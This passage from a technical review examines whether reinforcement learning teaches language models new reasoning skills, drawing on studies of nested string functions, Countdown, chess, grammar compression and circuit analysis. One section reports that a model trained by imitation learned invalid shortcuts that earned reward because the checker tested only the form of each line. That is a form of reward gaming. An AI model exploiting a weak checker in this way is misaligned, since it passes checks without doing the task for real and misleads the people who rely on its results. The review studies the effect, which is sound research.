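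They then used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for instance, 95 − 14 + 18 = 99), to test whether the model had learned something about combining skills in general. They taught another copy of the model the string functions and the basics of Countdown, then gave it reinforcement learning on strings only. Before the reinforcement learning, this copy solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. That rose to about 20% after practice on single string functions, and to 35% after practice that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised nesting string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely at the puzzles.

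The transfer is surprising because Countdown requires searching for a combination that fits, while the string problems state the combination. Pair problems also reward longer, more careful work, which might help with any puzzle. The comparison with single-function problems shows that practice on strings alone was not enough, but it doesn't show which aspect of the pair problems helped with Countdown.

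The comparison with imitation also needs some caution, because the first-stage model solved few pair problems and so there were few correct answers to imitate. Imitation also learned nothing from wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less likely. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model might have worked better. Still, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the same contrast in a model whose entire pretraining data was known. Imitating correct answers improved the model early, but the gains then levelled off. With reinforcement learning, the model went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples.

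### Results that disagree

In other experiments, models have been less able to combine skills they learned separately. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill, and then tested it on problems that need both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factor into $(x^3-1)(x^2+1)$ and $(x^2-4)(x^2+1)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but it did not improve accuracy on the combined problem.

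Several of the same researchers got a very different result on programming tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons and give a ball's exact position at a stated time. They trained it on six kinds of simulation separately, including rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and several balls at once. Some tests combined two kinds, such as a moving container with gravity. Others used qualitatively different motion, for example starting conditions that make a ball bounce up and down the same line forever.

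Park, Kaur and Arora trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on puzzles with more numbers. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), Kong, Liu and colleagues reused Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions with three nested functions, then gave two copies of it 300 steps of reinforcement learning, one on single functions and the other on three nested functions. They tested both copies on unseen combinations of four functions.

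| Study | Reinforcement learning on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OMEGA* | Two mathematical skills, separately | Problems that need both | Usually no more than about 6 points higher; best pairs 7.5 and 15 points higher |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Six kinds of simulation, separately | Unseen combinations | From near zero to 60–70% |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | The same | Qualitatively new motion | Near zero after training |
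| Park, Kaur and Arora | Puzzles with three or four numbers | Five numbers | 68–75% solved within 32 tries |
| Park, Kaur and Arora | The same | Six numbers | 41–45% solved within 32 tries |
| Kong and colleagues | Single functions | Four nested functions | From 4.8% to 14.8% |
| Kong and colleagues | Three nested functions | Four nested functions | From 4.8% to 42.6% |

### What explains the differences

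Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training in *OMEGA* gave the model no reason to practise combining skills, because every training problem needed only one. Experiments by Kong and colleagues support this. In one, they removed 8 of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning. Adding them back as single-function problems did little to improve performance on deeper combinations that used them, but adding them back inside combinations recovered most of the lost performance.

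*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in tasks with data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step problem might ask for one insertion into a list, and a compound problem for a series of insertions and deletions. Training on compound problems improved performance on both kinds. Training on single-step problems improved performance on those problems, but brought only small gains on chains of insertions and little or no gain on chains that mixed insertions with deletions. A small trial with requests that call for several software tools showed the same asymmetry.

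They also explain this mathematically. The chance of failing a compound problem is at most the single-step error rate multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is at least the number of steps, and it grows when a chain leads the model into situations that were rare in single-step training. With a 2% error rate and ten steps, the model fails at most 20% of the time if training contained those situations as often as real chains do. If some of them were five times rarer in training, the limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Conversely, a model that reliably solves compound problems must be good at their first steps, because each first step is itself a single-step problem and a mistake there usually spoils the final answer.

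Compound problems also give a model more practice. He and colleagues kept the number of training steps equal, but a compound problem contains several operations and a single-step problem only one. The extra practice may account for part of the difference on chains, but it doesn't explain the results well on their hardest task, in which the model works out branches separately and then merges them into a tree. Every model was almost perfect on the single steps of that task, yet the one trained on single steps still fell to nearly zero on larger trees.

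A lack of training in combining skills can't be the whole explanation, because the bouncing-ball model wasn't trained on combinations either, and neither were the models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the bouncing-ball model's success to the way programs fit together. A programmer can put code for gravity and code for a moving container in the same simulation with little change to either. The problems in *OMEGA*, by contrast, require an idea about how the parts fit. For example, knowing how to find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961 does not by itself reveal that polynomials have common divisors too.

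This fits the formula with $c$. Pretrained models have been trained on many programs that combine several skills, so they may only need to improve at the individual skills. A model without that background also has to learn how to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning extended combinations that SFT had introduced, but could not produce combinations when the model had learned only single skills.

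However, no experiment has isolated this explanation. The bouncing-ball study used a different model from *OMEGA* and trained it on 6,000 problems instead of 1,000. Its success rate also stayed near zero for about 200 steps before jumping to 70%, so a shorter run would have looked like a failure.

The difficulty of a combination depends on its shape as well as its length. In Countdown, the only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3). Someone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before working out the divisor. Park, Kaur and Arora found that models had particular difficulty with such expressions. When their smallest model wrote a four-number expression whose main operation was division, it was right 88% of the time if the numbers were split evenly between the two sides, 77% if three were on the left, and 61% if three were on the right. Larger models had the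 same order of difficulty, with smaller gaps. All these expressions use three operations, so $p^n$ with a single value of $p$ would give the same accuracy for all of them.

Old skills may also need to resemble the new task closely. *RL Grokking Recipe* includes puzzles in which a program, written in an invented language, sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model solved none of the puzzles in one family within 128 tries, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising to nearly 100%.

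Easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. The target puzzles asked the program to find a sequence of colours. It succeeded after earlier practice on matching colour patterns, but not after practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as numbers. Even partial credit failed on another, harder family of puzzles.

### Whether a reliable combination counts as new

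Yuan and colleagues count a combination as a new skill if it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The main reason to agree is that the combination does something none of its parts can do. Reversing *cat* and then shifting each letter forward by one gives *ubd*, which neither step gives alone. Also, if combinations didn't count, very little would, since every computer program is a combination of instructions from a small set, and a language model can already produce every token. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture consisted mostly of known ideas, but mathematicians still regard it as a discovery. Yuan and colleagues add that psychologists have long described human learning in this way, citing John Anderson's 1982 account of people acquiring skills by combining old ones and then making the result automatic.

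The opposing view is that the model learned nothing beyond the parts. Someone who stops making slips in subtraction can finish longer divisions than before, but few people would say they have learned a new kind of arithmetic. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for new capabilities but comes close to conceding this point. It describes RLVR as amplifying single steps, which looks like creating new abilities when one considers whole problems.

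Both sides have a good case, but about different experiments. When the product of the single-step accuracies predicts accuracy on the whole problem, as it largely did with the invented calculations, training has made old skills more reliable. The ability to solve long problems may still be new in the sense that, before training, no practical number of samples would have produced a solution. When the model does each step reliably but still fails the whole problem, as with the string functions, it has to change how it combines the steps. Even then, it would be odd to count every combination as a separate new skill. Yuan and colleagues' 25 functions allow 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 triples, but a model that has learned to nest functions has learned one skill that applies to all of them.

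The string model may also have already had that ability but stopped using it. The first stage fine-tuned it on 116,000 examples that each involved only one function. This could have taught a general-purpose model to look for one function and stop, and reinforcement learning on pairs may then have undone the habit. Pass@k can't rule this out. A better test would be to prompt the first-stage model to apply the inner function and then the outer one. If it then solved most pairs, reinforcement learning would have elicited the ability to combine functions. If it still failed, the case that reinforcement learning had created the ability would be much stronger.

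One of the Countdown experiments doesn't fit either description. Park, Kaur and Arora removed from training every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C, along with all four-number extensions of that form. Their smallest model learned to solve such puzzles anyway, first with three numbers and then with four. It could already divide, add and combine the two, since the base model sometimes wrote expressions of this form. But the base model very rarely wrote them for the puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers gave it 512 times the training budget. The model mainly learned to tell when to use that combination.

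## Choosing, improving and building strategies

If a model can already write expressions of the form A/B + C and learns which Countdown puzzles to use them on, it has become better at choosing between strategies. A strategy here is a repeatable way of solving a class of problems, visible in the model's written steps. Reinforcement learning might also help a model carry out a strategy with fewer mistakes, or build a strategy it lacked.

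Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 53. It may know both long multiplication and a shortcut, the difference of squares, which gives 50² − 3² = 2,491 almost at once. If training leads it to use the shortcut whenever two numbers are equally far above and below a round number, training has improved its choice of strategy. If training stops it from dropping carried digits in long multiplication, training has improved its execution. If the model knew only long multiplication and discovered the difference of squares while being rewarded for right answers, training has built a new strategy.

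All three changes could raise a test score by the same amount. Telling them apart requires knowing which strategies the model had beforehand, and outsiders rarely know what a model's pretraining data contained.

### Habits left by pretraining

DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to check its work and change its approach during reinforcement learning, so the training seemed to have created these habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen's answers already contained far more checking, backtracking, setting of subgoals and working backwards from the target than Llama's.

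Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed these habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples with filler in place of reasoning left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not help. When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking more common and the other two rarer. Reinforcement learning kept the useful habits, but without the examples it had not produced them in Llama within 250 steps.

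Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so nobody can say how much backtracking it contains. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of data. The mixtures contained mathematics problems with solutions in three recognisable styles, two in code and one in prose. During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a model came to write nearly all its solutions in one style, often after a single pass through the questions.

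Models usually settled on the style in which they had been most accurate. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in the other, but quickly switched to the second, which was more accurate. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the less accurate style in pretraining, the new model settled on that style and ended with a lower score. Pretraining therefore affected which style a model chose, as well as which styles it could choose from. Choosing between styles did not account for all the gains, however, since a model pretrained on a single style also improved.

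Sudden improvement alone doesn't show that a model has learned a new strategy, because strengthening a rare existing one can also make performance jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun et al.) treats long flat periods followed by abrupt success as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover procedures, and reports the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model. But suppose a model already uses a strategy in one of every million attempts, and each training step raises the odds of using it by 5%. The strategy's probability stays below 1% for about 190 steps, then passes 50% about 95 steps later.

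In contrast, *OMEGA*, by Sun and colleagues, found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a qualitatively new strategy. Both studies used models whose pretraining is largely unknown, so neither can establish which strategies the models had at the start.

### Forward and backward reasoning

*Select and Improve* controlled which strategies a model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned for an unfamiliar task. The task is arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around to 0 after 10, so 7 + 6 = 2. Each problem gives the numbers arbitrary new names, which makes it harder for the model to rely on familiar sums. The model's pretraining data is unknown, but the researchers wrote all the worked solutions for this task.

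In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, while backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes them. Either strategy can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but each is awkward for one kind. A model that reasons forward on an inversion problem, for instance, has to carry an unknown $x$ through every operation and solve an equation at the end.

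The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five operations. One saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and the last a random mixture. They then ran GRPO on problems with either two to five or six to nine operations. These are the resulting accuracies on problems with six to nine operations:

| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before GRPO | GRPO on 2–5 operations | GRPO on 6–9 operations |
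|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

The backward-only model had no other strategy to choose, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems came from better execution. It needed practice on long problems to reach that accuracy. The model with both strategies improved on evaluation problems even when it practised on short problems, because it learned to stop solving evaluation problems backwards. Choosing correctly helped much less on inversion problems, since its backward reasoning still failed over many operations. Practice on long problems improved both choice and execution, and overall accuracy reached 95.7%. The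 model learned to choose within about 40 training steps, but its execution kept improving long afterwards.

The single-strategy models stalled at about 60% and 50% overall, and neither developed the missing strategy. They solved nearly all the problems that suited their strategy and about 11% of the others, compared with the 9% expected from guessing among eleven numbers.

A strategy can also become more common because it suits most of the practice problems. When 90% of the practice problems were evaluation problems, the fraction of answers with forward reasoning rose to match. The researchers suggest that the increase in backtracking in models such as DeepSeek-R1 may have a similar cause. In contrast, Zhao and colleagues' models settled on one style for everything, perhaps because GSM8K questions are similar enough for one style to suit them all.

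### Why one model learned to combine and another did not

*Select and Improve* also includes chained problems, in which the answer to one part becomes a number in the next. When the worked solutions included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains. Without those examples it brought none, although the model could solve the individual parts. However, Yuan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to nest string functions without such examples. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

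Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs of functions, the shortest possible combination, which it occasionally solved before training. The arithmetic model instead started with chains of at least three parts, some with two operations per part.

The arithmetic rewards were also noisier. A guess has a 9% chance of being right, so about 53% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one correct answer, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Correct guesses are much less likely when the answer is a string such as *tiheasaehit*. The noise in the arithmetic rewards may also have made it harder for the single-strategy models to find the other strategy.

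The string model was also larger, with 8 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, and it had presumably seen many nested function calls in ordinary code. He and colleagues likewise improved general-purpose models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on chains of data-structure operations, without first showing them any example chains. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. A simple first experiment would give the arithmetic model reinforcement learning on two-part chains before moving to longer ones.

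### Practice at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much the difficulty of the practice problems matters. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each problem was a story, for example about animals in a zoo, with quantities linked by arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

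GRPO raised pass@1 on problems with 2 to 10 operations but not pass@128, whatever the difficulty of the practice problems. The pretrained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 tries. Practising these raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model had scored near zero. Zhang and colleagues say that such gains disappear when the practice problems are too easy or too hard for the model.

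This supports Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that earlier studies missed such gains because the base models could already solve the problems they used. The need for practice at the right difficulty may also explain why the arithmetic model failed on long chains, if it rarely solved one except by luck.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the pretraining data. Every model learned problems with up to 20 operations in one kind of story, and some also saw two-operation problems in a second kind. All the models had the same reinforcement learning on both kinds. Afterward, models could not use their skill in the second kind of story if it had made up none or only 0.1% of their pretraining data, but if it had made up 1%, they could solve problems of up to 20 operations there too.

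The 1% exposure that Zhang and colleagues call "sparse" is about 100 million of 10 billion tokens, enough for many simple problems. So reinforcement learning did not supply the basics of the new setting, but once the model had those basics, it could learn to build long solutions from them.

They also compared the structure of these solutions with that of problems from the first kind of story. Solutions with up to 10 operations mostly repeated familiar structures, while longer ones more often had new structures. These new structures are weak evidence for new strategies, because longer problems allow many more possible structures even if the model solves each one in the same way.

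Demonstrations and rewards were also useful for different problems. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues used part of the computation for "mid-training", in which the model continued to learn from worked solutions, now to problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range. A larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

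### Moves that a chess model had almost ruled out

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined how reinforcement learning changes individual choices. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. They then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move matched the solution. They estimated how likely a model was to play each legal move by averaging over 128 samples of its written reasoning.

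On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's three most probable moves before GRPO, and training made it more probable. On harder puzzles, GRPO more often brought into the top three a correct move that had started outside it with a probability below 5%. Shen and colleagues call this tail discovery. In one puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95%. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and GRPO then made the correct move the most probable, though it had still been unlikely after fine-tuning. But on hard puzzles GRPO also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already probable.

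These changes don't look like uniform sharpening, which Karan and Du had used to match some of the gains from reinforcement learning. For a 50-million-parameter model, Shen and colleagues fitted the single exponent that best turned the move probabilities before GRPO into those after it. After 750 steps, that exponent was 1.35, and it accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

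A probability below 5% is a loose threshold for calling a move rare. A move with a probability of 4% has about a 48% chance of turning up at least once in 16 tries, so an ordinary number of tries is often enough to find it. Rarity matters more when a puzzle needs several such moves, since three in a row would turn up only about once in 16,000 tries. In practice, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during GRPO for the larger models, perhaps because stronger wrong moves offset much of the benefit.

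A model can also start finding the right move without learning a new way to search for it. GRPO made the models consider more and better candidate moves, but it did not make them look further ahead. They mostly got better at carrying out the search they had learned in fine-tuning.

### A grammar in which the strategy is visible

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) introduces a task in which a new strategy would show up in the model's written steps. The task uses 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more fixed strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. A contraction reverses an expansion, so *nd* can turn back into *q*.

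Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on random sequences of expansions and contractions. Each line applied one rule, and the sequences were not aimed at any goal. For reinforcement learning, they gave the model a long string and a target letter, and asked it to reduce the string to the letter. Given *ndiq* and the target *a*, it could write:

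*ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*

The model had to finish within 256 tokens. A solution with one contraction per line fit within that limit only at the easiest of five levels. Each level had 16 test problems, and the pretrained model solved none at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 tries.

GRPO first made the model more reliable at single contractions. The model then began to produce compressed steps. Some skipped an intermediate result, as in *nds* → *a*, which leaves out *qs*. Others performed two separate contractions at once, as in *ndiq* → *qs*. The model gradually settled on a stable set of these steps and reused them. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check whether each compressed step was valid.

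Although sixteen problems is a small sample, the base model clearly failed at the two hardest levels. All 16,384 of its attempts at each level were unsuccessful, which by the rule of three puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. But this result depends on the length limit, which Abdulsalam and colleagues chose so that ordinary solutions would not fit. With more room, the base model might have solved some of the problems one contraction at a time. GRPO made a shorter method available, but this doesn't show that the problems were beyond the base model's understanding of the rules.

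### What pretraining had to supply

Whether models reliably developed the compressed steps depended on how they were pretrained. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight that controlled how likely a contraction was whenever one was possible. If a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a 25% chance, while a weight of 4 gave it about 57%. Higher weights led to more contractions and longer runs of them. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed compressed steps, while at higher weights the steps appeared earlier and more often.

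To test whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, they pretrained another model with about as many contractions as at weight 2 but fewer in a row. It behaved much like the model with weight 1. So besides knowing the individual rules, the model needed practice in applying several contractions in a row, even though pretraining included no compressed steps.

That makes the grammar experiment better evidence for building than the string-function experiment. Yuan and colleagues began the string-function experiment with a general-purpose model, which, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out, had probably seen many kinds of composition. In the grammar experiment, the pretraining data contained the parts and short sequences of them, but not the compressed strategy.

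### Why imitation kept the invalid shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried imitation, training the model only on its own successful answers. The model improved at first but then stalled, and it ended up writing many invalid shortcuts, which are contractions that no combination of rules permits. These could earn a reward because the checker only tested whether the lines had the right form, followed on from one another and ended with the target letter.

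GRPO discouraged many of these shortcuts because it also learned from failures. Suppose a group of $G$ answers contains $n$ successes, and some kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside clipping, the penalty and differences between tokens, adding up the advantages of the answers that contain the step gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

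The square root is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures. GRPO therefore favours a step if it is more common among the successes than the failures, and discourages it if it is less common.

The experiments used groups of four answers. Suppose two answers succeed and two fail, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The bracket is then 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Imitation uses only the two successes, so the model learns to copy the shortcut from one of them along with the useful steps around it.

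Abdulsalam and colleagues show that imitation and reinforcement learning would initially push the model in the same direction if samples were unlimited and the update were very small. This explains why imitation starts well. The two methods differ because the model is trained repeatedly on small samples, in which successful answers contain unhelpful steps by chance.

GRPO discourages invalid steps only if they occur more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. If an invalid shortcut reliably led to the target letter, GRPO would reinforce it too. Checking the steps directly is safer. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

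### The same test with Qwen

In the grammar, *nds* → *a* always involves the same letters, so a model could memorise it as one more rule. One grammar that Abdulsalam and colleagues published has 38 rules, which allow about 200 ways to skip a single intermediate result. A model could learn each of these separately without learning to compress steps in general.

A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, adds a test that makes memorising harder. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, in which gates such as AND, OR and XOR combine true-or-false inputs. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so *Y* XOR *Y* is always false. They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. They first fine-tuned the model on what the gates do and how to remove one gate per line, then used GRPO to reward correct final answers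 of at most 128 tokens.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 test problems that fitted within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 tries. After GRPO, the model had 16 tries at problems that required it to save one, two, three or four lines. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 respectively, and every step in these solutions was valid. The researchers then counted how often it correctly used particular compressed steps on circuits where they applied:

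| Compressed step | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| *X* XOR (*Y* XOR *Y*) → *X* | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| *X* AND (*Y* XOR NOT *Y*) → *X* | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| *X* OR (*Y* XOR *Y*) → *X* | No | 7 of 9 |
| (*X* AND *Y*) OR *X* → *X* | No | 0 of 11 |

Each correct use involved different variables, so the model had learned more than a list of fixed strings. It also applied the third step, which it had not needed in training. That step resembles the first two because the bracket has a constant value in all three. The last step works for a different reason, and the model never used it. Through GRPO, the model had learned to extend one kind of compression but not to compress circuits in general.

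This result is harder to interpret than the grammar result because Qwen's pretraining data probably included many examples of people skipping steps in algebra and logic. As with the string functions, GRPO may also have partly undone a habit from fine-tuning, here the habit of removing one gate per line.

### When a shorter procedure counts as new

A valid compressed step follows from rules the model already knew, which is a reason not to call it new. A student who goes straight from 3*x* + 4 = 19 to *x* = 5, without writing 3*x* = 15, hasn't learned any new algebra. A compressed step also doesn't require outside information, because a model with enough room to work could derive it from the rules.

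A language model may need a new ability to leave out a line of working. The model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so a written intermediate result serves as working memory. If the model skips that result, it has to reach a later one without it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare compressed steps to the patterns that expert chess players recognise and the lemmas that mathematicians reuse. A lemma states only what its proof has established, but it can make a much longer proof manageable.

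Whether the step counts as new therefore depends partly on the length limit. With a generous limit, the grammar model may already have been able to solve the hard problems, in which case GRPO only made its solutions shorter. Solutions within 256 tokens were outside the model's accessible support, and GRPO brought them inside. The 256-token limit is the relevant one if the model will have to work within it, but it would be misleading to say that the trained model solves problems the base model could not solve at any length.

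It also matters whether the model has learned a procedure or a collection of answers. There is more reason to call a compressed step a new strategy if it works with new variables and carries over to a related problem than if it works only for a particular string. The first three circuit steps partly meet that standard. The grammar steps might all be memorised rules, although they must still have come from somewhere other than the pretraining examples.

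The written steps don't show what happens inside the model when it skips a line. A model that writes *nds* → *a* may still apply the two old rules in turn without writing the intermediate result, or it may have stored the whole contraction as a new rule, and the text would be the same in either case.

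## Whether the same circuits do the work

To find out whether a model that writes *nds* → *a* still applies its old rules, researchers have to examine the computation that produces the text. They search for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for a particular behaviour. If the circuit behind a trained model's new behaviour was already active in the base model, that is a reason to think training brought out an existing mechanism.

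### Finding a circuit

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components can use.

The basic method for finding a circuit is activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model. A model should continue "Anna and Tom met at the shop. Tom gave a book to" with *Anna*. If the second sentence starts with *Anna* instead, the model should continue with *Tom*. A researcher runs the model on both texts and saves each attention head's output. She then runs the second text again, but replaces one head's output with the output saved from the first. If *Anna* becomes more likely, that head carries information that affects the answer. Repeating this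 for every head shows which ones affect the answer most.

A head may affect the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by swapping the head's output while holding the other later components at their original outputs, so the swap can reach only one chosen destination. Researchers can work backwards from the prediction to map which heads supply information to which others. Testing every component this way is slow, so many studies estimate the effect of a swap from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to each component's output.

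Researchers then check the circuit by ablating (disabling) components, for instance by setting their outputs to zero. Performance should drop when they ablate the circuit and stay mostly intact when they ablate everything else.

A model can use the same circuit components for different tasks (reuse across tasks) or for one task before and after training (persistence across training). Persistence is more direct evidence that the model has not learned something new, because it suggests that training improved a mechanism the model already had. Reuse only suggests that the model already had many of the parts for a new task before it could do it.

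### One circuit for two puzzles

An early study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. One was the task with names described above. The other listed three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them.

In the name task, some heads detect the name that appears twice. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore it, and mover heads copy the remaining name into the answer. In the colour task, some heads detect the object that appears twice, other heads pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour. Merullo and colleagues included in each circuit roughly the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

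GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name in the first task but got only 49.6% of the colours right. Its inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head to attend only to the two wrong colours. A negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

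This repair doesn't show that the model could have found the colours unaided, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong ones. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that is close to crossing out wrong answers directly. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. So the later part of the circuit could already use the right signal, but the model lacked a way to produce it.

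The overlap was smaller in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads still played similar roles in both tasks, so counting shared heads can miss a shared method.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied whether circuits persist through fine-tuning. They used a test of entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts about things mentioned in a text. The model is given a text listing which object is in each of seven boxes and is tested on what one of them contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%.

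Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Its heads mostly work out the position of the right object in the text and pass that position on to a last group, which fetches the object's name. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages and leaving the MLP blocks in place:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
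|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. In the arithmetic models, the 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved either these heads or the information that reached them. Fine-tuning had also added heads to the circuit, since a new search in these models found circuits of about 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72 and worked in the same way.

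To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues gave Goat-7B and Llama-7B the same text and replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama-7B with Goat-7B's. Llama-7B performed as well as Goat-7B when they replaced the outputs of the name-fetching heads. This works only if the two models represent the information in much the same way, so it is good evidence that fine-tuning kept the old mechanism.

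This result is weaker evidence that the name-fetching heads themselves had improved. Those heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already contain the answer and reflect any improvement earlier in the circuit. Patching the heads that pass on the object's position also helped a lot, so at least some of the improvement probably arose before the name-fetching heads.

### A wrapper over an old ability

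In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models whose abilities they had chosen. They wrote some abilities directly into a model's weights with a tool that converts programs into transformers, and taught others by training small models on artificial grammars.

In one experiment, a model that could count one letter in a string was fine-tuned to count another. Suppose the old letter is *a*, the new one is *b*, and every fine-tuning example has exactly three more *b*s than *a*s. The model can then get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding three. Jain and colleagues call this added step a wrapper, because it changes the output of the old ability but leaves the ability itself in place. A model that relies on this wrapper fails on strings where the difference isn't three.

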